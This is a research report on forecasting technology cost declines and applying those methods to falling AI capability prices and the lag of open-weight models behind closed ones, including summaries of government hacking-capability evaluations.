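Errors grew quickly as forecasts extended further into the future. The square root of the logarithmic error rose linearly, by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error that gave a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. These ranges reflect the average error, so actual costs could easily fall outside them.

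### Thousands of forecasts from six prices each

Farmer and Lafond asked whether forecasters can know in advance how large their errors are likely to be. They forecast the prices of 53 improving technologies from every possible starting year, each time using only the six most recent yearly prices. This gave 8,212 forecasts, and they used the 6,391 that extended no more than 20 years ahead.

Raw errors for beer and memory chips are hard to compare because memory prices fluctuate far more. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's volatility, estimated from the same six prices, and then by the amount the theory predicts errors will grow over the forecast horizon. If the theory is right, the scaled errors for all technologies and horizons should follow a single Student t distribution.

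Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the theory predicted, with little sign of the extreme misses that a fatter-tailed distribution would produce. The version of the theory that assumed independent shocks failed because actual squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. With a correction of 0.63 for shocks that carry over from one period to the next, the predictions matched the errors well at almost every horizon.

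Farmer and Lafond also simulated 10,000 datasets in which the theory was true and measured how far each one deviated from the ideal distribution. With the correction at 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the simulations deviated more than the real data, depending on the measure, so the data gave no reason to reject the theory. With the correction at 0.25, at most about 1% did. The first result is weaker evidence because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit these same errors, although that single number had to fit 20 horizons at once.

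The table converts the normalised errors back into prices. It gives the factor by which a forecast from six yearly prices would typically be too high or too low. About a third of forecasts should miss by more than this factor.

| Years ahead | Middling technology (volatility 0.07) | Solar modules (0.15) | Transistors (0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
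| 20 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 23 |

A ten-year forecast is accurate enough for planning a chemical plant, but for transistors it gives little more than the direction of prices. Longer price records make forecasts somewhat more accurate. For solar modules, using 17 yearly prices instead of six reduces the typical ten-year error from a factor of 2.9 to about 2.2.

Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias toward overestimating or underestimating progress. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than predicted, although few of the records were long enough to test this.

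The number of forecasts makes the evidence look broader than it is. Long records allow many more forecasts than short ones, and the longest, for American milk, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391, or about a fifth. Forecasts from neighbouring years also share most of their data, so their errors tend to be correlated. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this overlap by giving their simulated datasets the same structure. They also report that weighting every technology equally gave similar results.

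### Wright's law against Moore's law

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test for Wright's law on 51 of these technologies. They left out DNA sequencing because they had no production figures for it, and electric ranges because production had not grown. In the vast majority of cases, forecasts from the two laws were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate overall, and its advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

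Neither Wright's law nor Moore's law fit better for every technology. For titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.075 under Wright's law and 0.099 under Moore's law. For hard disks, Wright's law fit worse, with a standard deviation of 0.364 compared with 0.314 under Moore's law.

The test also favored Wright's law because Lafond and colleagues used the true production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would not have. Farmer and Lafond suspect that production departs from exponential growth more systematically than cost does, so predicting production would add its own error. That error could easily cancel the small advantage of Wright's law.

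### Experts and energy models

A curve with large errors may still be better than the alternatives. One alternative is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of likely future costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared how well experts and four methods based on Wright's or Moore's law predicted the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. They made the curve forecasts as of various past years.

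The curves predicted costs better than the experts did. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre. The experts did worse partly because they were overconfident. They again generally gave narrower ranges than the curves in a separate set of forecasts for 2030.

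The curves were biased too, with both methods overestimating 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data could not show. This is weak evidence of a lasting bias. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and the technologies were independent, at least five of the six costs would be overestimated about 11% of the time. The technologies were not independent, because the same policies affected several of them. The comparison also covered at most ten years, and Meng and colleagues warn against assuming that curves beat experts for most technologies.

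The energy models that inform climate policy did much worse on solar power. These are large computer models used to project which energy sources the world will use and what they will cost. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a fall of about 23%, whereas costs fell by about 80%.

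Many of these models include Wright's law, so the law itself was probably not to blame. Way and colleagues point instead to limits that modellers added by hand. Some models cap how fast the world can build solar plants, and some set a floor on the cost. Modellers added these limits because a model that accounts for future cost declines may otherwise project solar plants being built faster than anyone could build them. But real costs fell below one floor after another, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that supports using floors. A forecaster who expects a price to level off should be able to identify a part of the cost that is not falling. Farmer and Lafond do this for coal-fired electricity. Fuel made up about 40% of its cost, and the price of coal had shown no long-term trend in 150 years.

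Way and colleagues' hindcasts for solar, wind and batteries were much more accurate, with most later costs inside the 95% ranges. The comparison slightly favours their method, because they gave it the actual figures for later construction, while the models had to calculate these. The modelling teams also call their results projections rather than forecasts. Neither point explains why all 2,905 projections erred in the same direction. A forecast published in 2010, which used Wright's law without error bars, also came far closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than any of the models did.

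In October 2025 *Clean technology cost projections* reported that many projections were still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir explained such pessimism to Quartz by saying that experts who predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years risk being "laughed out of the room", even though the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast.

Experts have also made the opposite mistake of expecting progress that didn't happen. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

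### The technologies that the samples leave out

Nuclear power is also the standard counterexample to experience curves. The cost of US nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled over the period Farmer and Lafond show, even as the industry gained experience. It is one of the 13 technologies they dropped for showing no significant fall in cost.

Each of Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts used only six prices, but they chose which technologies to include by looking at the whole record, including the years they were about to forecast. A product that became cheaper for six years and then stalled for fifteen could be excluded, and the results would then omit the forecasts that missed the stall. The results therefore show how accurate the curve is for technologies that keep improving. A forecaster doesn't know in advance whether a particular technology will.

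The technologies in these studies had already been selected in other ways. Nagy and colleagues accepted only products with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excluded any product abandoned sooner. Lafond and colleagues used experience curves that other researchers had already published, and they acknowledge that this probably creates a strong sample bias. Way and colleagues think that the costs of the great majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. One of their examples is capturing carbon dioxide from power stations and factories, which has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

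The sample is also narrow. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. Many of these records come from a 1972 book, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of making plastics and other petrochemicals. Hindcasts on those records therefore exclude what may have been the largest shock to these products.

Nuclear power shows that not every technology gets cheaper with experience, but supporters of experience curves can fairly reply that a curve fitted to rising costs predicts further rises. Way and colleagues applied Wright's law to nuclear power this way and estimated that a future relying on it would be far more expensive than one relying on solar and wind. Their method also gives every improving technology some chance of becoming more expensive.

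This answer doesn't cover technologies whose trend reverses. The cost of building coal power stations fell for much of the twentieth century but began to rise around 1980, so a curve fitted in 1975 would have wrongly predicted that it would keep falling. Farmer and Lafond reply that their data contain several such breaks, so the errors they measured already include the effect. In their view, breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They also repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time with a random half of the technologies, and found the same pattern of error growth.

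The reply about breaks is convincing for technologies like those in the sample. The results from random halves of the sample are less reassuring, because every half of a biased sample has the same bias. The published error ranges are therefore probably too narrow for a technology chosen before anyone knows how it will turn out. The hindcasts can't be used to estimate how much too narrow they are, because the necessary records are missing.

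### With only three or four years of prices

Forecasters of AI prices have much shorter records than most of these tests used. Farmer and Lafond tried windows as short as five yearly prices. With four, the theory gives no finite value for the average squared error, because the estimate of volatility is so poor.

A forecaster can still calculate a range from four prices, but it may be too wide to use. If the volatility estimated from those prices is 0.4, about that of memory chips, the 95% range for the following year extends a factor of 7 above and below the median. With three prices and the same estimate, the factor is about 500. If the forecaster knew from other evidence that the volatility was 0.4, the factor would be about 2.5 with either three or four prices. A value for the volatility is therefore the most useful thing to take from other technologies.

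The hindcasts also suggest keeping the forecast horizon short. If the trend is estimated from three yearly changes, then by the third year of the forecast, error in that estimate adds as much uncertainty as new shocks do. For young technologies, the form of the curve is also uncertain, and *The structure of technological learning* advises against relying on a single default version.

The trend itself is harder to infer from other technologies. Of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, 48 became cheaper by less than 12% a year. Most of the evidence on technologies that became cheaper faster than that comes from transistors and memory chips. Way and colleagues suggest studying how far data on similar technologies can substitute for missing data.

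One such method has had some success. Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each project needs its own design, but not to predict future costs. They then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) reports that the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. However, three energy technologies are a small test, and wide ranges overlap with actual costs more easily than narrow ones. The ratings also describe physical equipment, so a forecaster would have to adapt them for software.

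With only a short record, a forecaster can't be sure that the technology belongs to the improving group. In Farmer and Lafond's original collection, 53 of 66 technologies (80%) did. That share is probably too high for technologies in general, given how the records were collected, but it may be too low for one whose price has just fallen steeply for four years. The forecaster should separately estimate the chance that the trend stops or reverses, and add it to the range from the formula.

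The faster a price falls, the less a given error in the price forecast affects the forecast date. The error in years is roughly the error in the logarithm of the price divided by the amount that logarithm falls each year. For solar modules, which became about 10% cheaper each year, missing the price by a factor of 1.8 means missing the date by about six years. If a price falls fivefold a year, missing it by a factor of three means missing the date by only about eight months. That would be an excellent forecast in most industries, but the error is longer than the whole four-to-seven-month buffer that AISI's tests of open-weight models suggest.

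## How to estimate the fall in the price of an AI capability

A forecaster needs to track the price at fixed capability, which is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a set score or completes a set task. Researchers can look up past prices for solar modules, which have been much the same product for decades, but an AI capability has no price list of its own. Developers rarely change what they charge for a model once it is on sale, so a capability gets cheaper mainly when a newer model does the same work for less. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) followed the posted prices of individual models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found a fall of only about 7% a year, so tracking models by name would suggest that AI was barely getting cheaper.

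### Building the price series

In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated this price for six benchmarks (standard tests) in four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it.
2. List every model that reaches the score, in order of release, with its price.
3. Keep a model only if it costs less than every earlier model on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the remaining prices against time. If the line falls by $b$ a year, the price falls by a factor of $e^b$ a year.

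One of its series starts with OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. These models were in turn the cheapest way to score at least that much:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
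| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but other methods give slower rates from the same six prices. A random walk with drift, which uses only the first and last prices, gives about 27-fold. Both figures leave out the months after Phi 4 came out, when no cheaper model appeared. Extending the record to March 2025 to include them lowers the rate to about 18-fold. About two thirds of the fall, on a log scale, happened in eleven weeks of early 2024, so the yearly rate depends heavily on how much of the quieter time before and after those weeks is included. A forecast should also start from the latest actual price, $0.12, rather than from the fitted line, which had already fallen to $0.08 by then.

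Test scores are noisy as well. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at around 3 percentage points, and Claude 3 Haiku reached the 33% threshold exactly. Searching for the cheapest model that passes tends to select models that passed by luck, which makes the ability look cheaper than it is. An easy check is to repeat the procedure with slightly higher and lower thresholds.

### Why the published rates differ so much

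Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of how fast prices fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress*, from MIT, estimated 5-fold to 10-fold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman with Luke Emberson, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, put the average at 13-fold. *Cost-of-Pass*, which measures the price per success, found very different rates on two mathematics tests. Zhu and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) both studied prices per token across the market and found the slowest declines.

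| Source | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from the cheapest model at a set score | November 2021 to February 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| *Cost-of-Pass* | A correct answer | Published April 2025 | 24.5-fold on MATH-500, 3.2-fold on AIME 2024 |
| *The Price of Progress* | A run of a whole test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
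| Roodman | A set score, by the cheapest route | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | A token from a typical model of set capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.4 to 2.4 with other methods) |
| Du | A token from a cheap or mid-priced model, whatever its ability | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9-fold (cheap), 1.6-fold (mid-priced) |

Du's figures are the easiest to set aside. They track what buyers pay in one segment of the market, where the models keep getting better, so they don't measure the price of a given ability.

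Some of the remaining spread comes from pricing tokens instead of tasks. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low. Epoch AI left them out of its 2025 analysis for this reason, while the MIT researchers multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used. Pricing by token probably isn't the main cause of the spread, because when Epoch AI compared the two measures for six of its trends, the largest difference was between a 400-fold fall a year per token and a 200-fold fall a year per test run.

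How new the ability is seems to matter more. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors arrive. Epoch AI's 2025 study started each series when a model set a new record, so it mostly measured the fast early phase. The MIT researchers found a similar pattern when they sorted models by GPQA Diamond score. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the top band and only 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

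The estimate also depends on the period it covers, although researchers disagree about how. *The Price of Progress* suggests that earlier studies covered an initial period when prices fell unusually fast. But when Epoch AI dropped all data from before January 2024, its median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold. Both findings could be right if prices fell exceptionally fast in the first months of 2024, as they did for GPT-4-level science answers, because the MIT data used in *The Price of Progress* begin only in April of that year.

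Rates also vary by subject. Roodman and Bye report that prices fell 16-fold to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games such as chess. SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software, is probably the closest test to hacking in these studies. The MIT estimate for it is a 4.7-fold fall a year, but this is based on only 13 prices, and the 90% interval runs from a yearly rise of about 50% to a 32-fold fall. Forecasters of cyberattacks would most like to know how fast long, practical computer work is getting cheaper, but there is still no good estimate of this.

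Zhu scored several hundred models on a common capability scale and estimated that the price per token for a model of constant capability fell unusually slowly. The price of the cheapest model above a fixed level, which is closer to what the other studies track, also fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year. However, both estimates use prices per token, so they miss any savings from newer models that need fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, but covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's list of cheapest routes, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

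For misuse, the cheapest way to get a result matters more than the typical price, so the MIT and Epoch AI estimates are better guides. A reasonable default is that the price falls 5-fold to 13-fold a year, and likely faster in the first year or so after a capability appears.

### A chosen example can outrun the average

Epoch AI illustrates its 13-fold average with a much steeper case. Roodman and Bye estimate that a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004. They give the fall as 725-fold, and over a year and a half that is

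$$725^{1/1.5} \approx 81$$

times a year. At the average rate the price would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months. The yearly rate may be higher still, because Epoch AI elsewhere dates the release of o3 to 16 April 2025. If the January date is the mistake, the fall took at most about 15 months and exceeds 160-fold a year.

Timing explains part of the gap, because the example starts at a model's release, when prices fall fastest. If the quarterly fall slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, a new ability becomes about 100 to 140 times cheaper in its first 18 months. That is well above 47 but still at most a fifth of 725.

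The rest probably comes from selection. A striking example is usually one of many possible pairs of models, and it tends to start with an expensive model and end just after a very cheap one appears. Shifting either date by a few months could change the rate a lot. A forecaster should therefore treat such examples as proof that a fall this large can happen, but take the expected rate from a method that includes every model and score.

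### Hardware, algorithms and competition

An AI capability can get cheaper because chips improve, because models need less computation, or because sellers accept smaller profits. *The Price of Progress* uses open-weight models to separate these causes. Any company with servers can sell access to such a model, so no seller can charge much more than its costs, and changes in the price should mostly reflect changes in technology rather than in profits.

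The lowest price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold a year across open-weight models. The researchers attribute the ratio of these two rates, about 1.2, to competition. They assume that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves a factor of about 3.2 for algorithms. The same steps on AIME, a set of problems in the style of an American school mathematics contest, give a similar figure for algorithms and a much larger one for competition.

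| Test | Total yearly fall | Hardware | Algorithms | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The factors multiply to give the total. "Algorithms" covers everything the other two factors don't explain, including better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. The split is rough. The 90% interval for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond runs from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold a year, so the data can't show that competition had any effect on that test.

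The split is still useful because some causes will last longer than others. Sellers can give up their profit margin only once, so a forecaster who expects margins to be thin already should leave competition out. The estimated fall in price is then about 4.6-fold a year on both tests. That rate is also sensible for an attacker who plans to run an open-weight model on rented servers.

Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier models are also quickly becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. That may be true of the commercial threat, but for misuse it matters that the cheapest supplier of an older capability may be one that nobody monitors. *The Price of Progress* reports that in November 2025, open-weight models offered most of the best value at low and middle prices on GPQA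 Diamond, while closed models led mainly at the highest scores.

### The newest abilities start at higher prices

The best models are getting more expensive to run, even as older capabilities get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Part of the progress on benchmarks comes from this extra spending. Among the models with the best value on GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast at a constant test cost.

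The philosopher Toby Ord argues that harder problems will stay expensive to solve if they need more inference, the computation used to run a model. The gu-log blog post *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises his reasoning. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but somebody has to pay for inference on every request.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Newer models also use fewer tokens for the same work. Denain gave the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where token use had dropped from 43 million to 5 million.

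Denain's reply is convincing for any ability that already exists, and most fears about misuse concern a fixed ability of this kind. But it doesn't show that the next ability will be cheap when it first appears, so Ord's worry still applies to new abilities. A forecaster needs both points, because rising inference costs affect the starting price and Denain's rate describes how fast the price then falls. Every tenfold increase in the starting price adds about 17 months to the wait for a given price if prices fall 5-fold a year, or about 11 months if they fall 13-fold.

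That extra time protects defenders only against attackers with small budgets. A government's intelligence service can afford to pay the starting price.

### Working out a forecast

An ability whose price falls 5-fold a year becomes 100 times cheaper in $\ln 100/\ln 5 \approx 2.9$ years. If the price falls 13-fold a year, this takes $\ln 100/\ln 13 \approx 1.8$ years. The ability's age can matter as much as which of these rates applies. If the decline slows as Roodman and Bye describe, a brand-new ability becomes 100 times cheaper in about 16 to 18 months. After two years on the market, when its price is falling 4.7-fold a year, becoming another 100 times cheaper takes about three years.

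The error formula for a random walk with drift turns a central forecast into a range. As an example, we use a yearly fall of 13-fold, which gives a drift of $\ln 13 \approx 2.56$, and forecast two years ahead ($\tau = 2$). Roodman's detailed data cover about three years, and coarser evidence goes back to late 2021, so $m = 4$ yearly changes is a fair compromise. We assume a yearly volatility of 1.0 in the logarithm of the price.

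- The central forecast is a fall of $13^2 = 169$-fold.
- The standard error is $\sqrt{2 + 2^2/4} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$.
- For an 80% range, the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 1.64, so the range extends 2.84 either side of $\ln 169 \approx 5.13$.

Converted back from logarithms, the 80% range for the fall in price over two years is about 10-fold to about 2,900-fold. If an ability costs $5,000 per success today, the central forecast for its cost in two years is about $30, with a range from under $2 to about $500. The chance that it will cost less than $100 by then is about 73%.

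The volatility of 1.0 is a guess, and it affects the result more than anything else in the calculation:

| Assumed yearly volatility | 80% range after two years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41-fold to 700-fold fall |
| 1.0 | 10-fold to 2,900-fold fall |
| 2.0 | 1.7-fold rise to 49,000-fold fall |

Some evidence supports the highest value. The line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to other technologies gives a volatility of about 2.0 at this drift, although no technology in their data improved nearly as fast. GPT-4-level science answers became 75 times cheaper in their first year and about 4 times cheaper in their second, and the standard deviation of those two changes is also about 2.0. But some of that difference comes from the usual slowdown rather than random variation. The price of a fixed ability is also unlikely to rise, because the cheapest model normally stays on sale and published weights stay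 available. A volatility of 1.0 is therefore a defensible middle value, but a forecaster should also show the results for other values.

The date by which the price falls a given amount is less uncertain than the price on a given date. With a volatility of 1.0, the central estimate for a 100-fold fall is 22 months, with an 80% range of about 13 to 41 months. This range is wide for a defender who has to plan a budget, but it is much easier to use than a price that could be off by a factor of 17 in either direction.

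### Where the estimates can fail

AI companies may be selling below cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors were paying for part of the price fall, and that the curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses. Subsidies could distort the curve, but they would have to be enormous to explain most of the fall. Suppose that for three years the price fell 13-fold a year while the true cost fell 5-fold a year. Sellers who covered their costs at the start would be charging about 6% of cost at the end. A smaller subsidy still matters for a forecast, because prices could stop falling or jump when investors stop paying.

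Benchmark scores can also rise without any gain in real ability, for instance when a model has seen the questions during training. This can badly distort the estimated price trend even when the ranking of models is right. Zhu could check nine of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale, and six behaved differently for models from different years, as they would if newer models had trained on them. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking, but it cut the estimated yearly price fall from 59% to 32% with one way of handling measurement error. With the most cautious way, the estimate dropped from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

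Faulty questions can also make test scores misleading. Stanford HAI (2026) cites a review that found 42% of questions invalid in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. A model with a very high score on such a test may have learned the wrong answers in the answer key. Private tests with checked questions avoid much of this problem, but few have a long enough record to fit a trend.

Tokens per task can rise while the price per token falls. If tokens become five times cheaper but a newer model uses three times as many, the price of the task falls only by a factor of about 1.7. Few people have recorded token use over time, so Zhu had to apply counts from the summer of 2026 to all earlier months. The resulting estimate was too uncertain to show whether the price of a completed task had risen or fallen. Zhu reported a per-task result in the first version of the paper but later withdrew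 it. Anyone who expects to forecast the price of a particular task should start recording attempts, tokens and successes now.

The available series are short and prices move in steps, so the estimated rate can depend on the dates chosen. Half of the decline in Zhu's main index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Starting the full series one month later lowers its yearly rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43 in logarithms. Epoch AI accepted trends based on as few as four prices. It helps to refit any short series with different start and end dates and report how much the rate changes.

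Wright's law is also hard to apply because nobody has settled what counts as cumulative production for AI. It could be tokens sold, computing power installed or money spent on research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If both keep growing at these rates, cumulative production will too. A price that falls 13-fold a year then has a learning rate of 69% if production is measured by agent capacity, and 84% if it is measured by computing capacity.

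Both versions give the same forecast as long as growth continues at the same pace. If a chip shortage slowed both kinds of growth to 2-fold a year, the price would fall about 3.2-fold a year with agent capacity as the measure of experience, and about 6.4-fold with computing capacity. Wright's law is supposed to be most useful when production changes course like this, but for AI its forecast would depend mainly on which measure the forecaster had picked. Until there is better evidence for one of them, fitting price against time is safer.

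## How to estimate when open-weight models will catch up

Falling prices make a capability affordable to more people, but as long as only closed models have it, the companies that control them can refuse to sell access. That protection ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. To estimate when this will happen, forecasters measure how long open-weight models have taken to catch up in the past and add that lag to the release date of a new closed model. Published estimates of the lag range from two to ten months, and much of the disagreement comes from how forecasters measure it.

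### Counting the days

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the lag of an open-weight model as

$$\text{lag} = D - T,$$

where $D$ is the model's release date and $T$ is the first date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this to the major releases since May 2024. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 64 days earlier, so the lag was 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. Among older models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130.

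A count that covers several years needs a score that keeps its meaning, and single tests wear out as models approach full marks. Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response estimate. This method comes from school examinations. It estimates the ability of every candidate and the difficulty of every question together, so examiners can compare candidates who sat different papers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the simplest version. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a model of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

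$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}.$$

A model's lag is smallest on the day it is released. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. If a new open-weight leader appears every four months and is always two months behind on its first day, the best open-weight model is between two and six months behind at any given time, and four months on average. Two people could therefore report "two months" and "four months" from the same data, if one measures the lag at release and the other averages it over time.

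The formula measures how long ago closed models passed an open-weight model's score, which can differ from how long open-weight models take to match a particular closed model. Suppose the best closed model scores 300 in January and 350 in July, and an open-weight model scores 305 in August. The formula gives a lag of one month, because closed models first passed 305 in July. But open-weight models took seven months to match the January model, and none has matched the July model yet. A forecaster who worries about what one particular closed model can do needs to count from that model's release until an open-weight model equals it.

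### The same model on different tests

Several groups measured GLM-5.2, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. Z.ai published the model's weights on 16 June 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, for example, combined four tests of long computer work into one score.

| Who measured | What they tested | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
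|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability, on an Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Coding, research and office work | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long simulated intrusions | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

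The longest lag is twice the shortest, even though the model and its release date are the same. Estimates of DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag vary similarly. AISI found it was five months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI put it about eight months behind overall.

Two people who compare the same models can still disagree about how far behind the open-weight one is. Raschka counted DeepSeek-R1 as 130 days behind OpenAI's o1-preview, the time between their releases. Cloutier and colleagues judged that R1 fell short of o1-preview on their tests, and that only an updated R1 closed the gap, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

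Averages over many models raise the same problem. In October 2025, Epoch AI tracked the best score to date on its Capabilities Index (ECI) among all models and among open-weight models. For each score that both groups had reached, it measured how much later the open-weight models got there. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times there was no lag, as in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored level with the best closed model.

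For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the year and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. This standard is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as level if it comes out ahead in just 5% of resampled scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average gap rose to six months.

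A rough check supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were on average 8 ECI points behind in those months, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so an 8-point gap is about seven months of progress.

The lag is longer still on tests that developers can't see. A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks compared when the first closed model and the first open-weight model reached each of a series of scores, which gave about 110 measurements. Open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the nine public tests and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on its own test of furniture assembly from photographs.

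Three to six months is a fair summary of how far open-weight models lag in general ability on public tests. Six to ten months fits the evidence better for dangerous abilities, which are more like long, unfamiliar tasks on private tests.

### The AI Security Institute's hacking tests

AISI's July 2026 study deserves the most weight in forecasts about cyberattacks, because it measured hacking directly. It has two parts.

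The first is a set of 70 tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding flaws in software, reverse-engineering a compiled program, attacking websites or breaking codes. AISI rates 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

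The second part uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses planted by experts. In "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished about as far along as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leader in hacking even when it was new.

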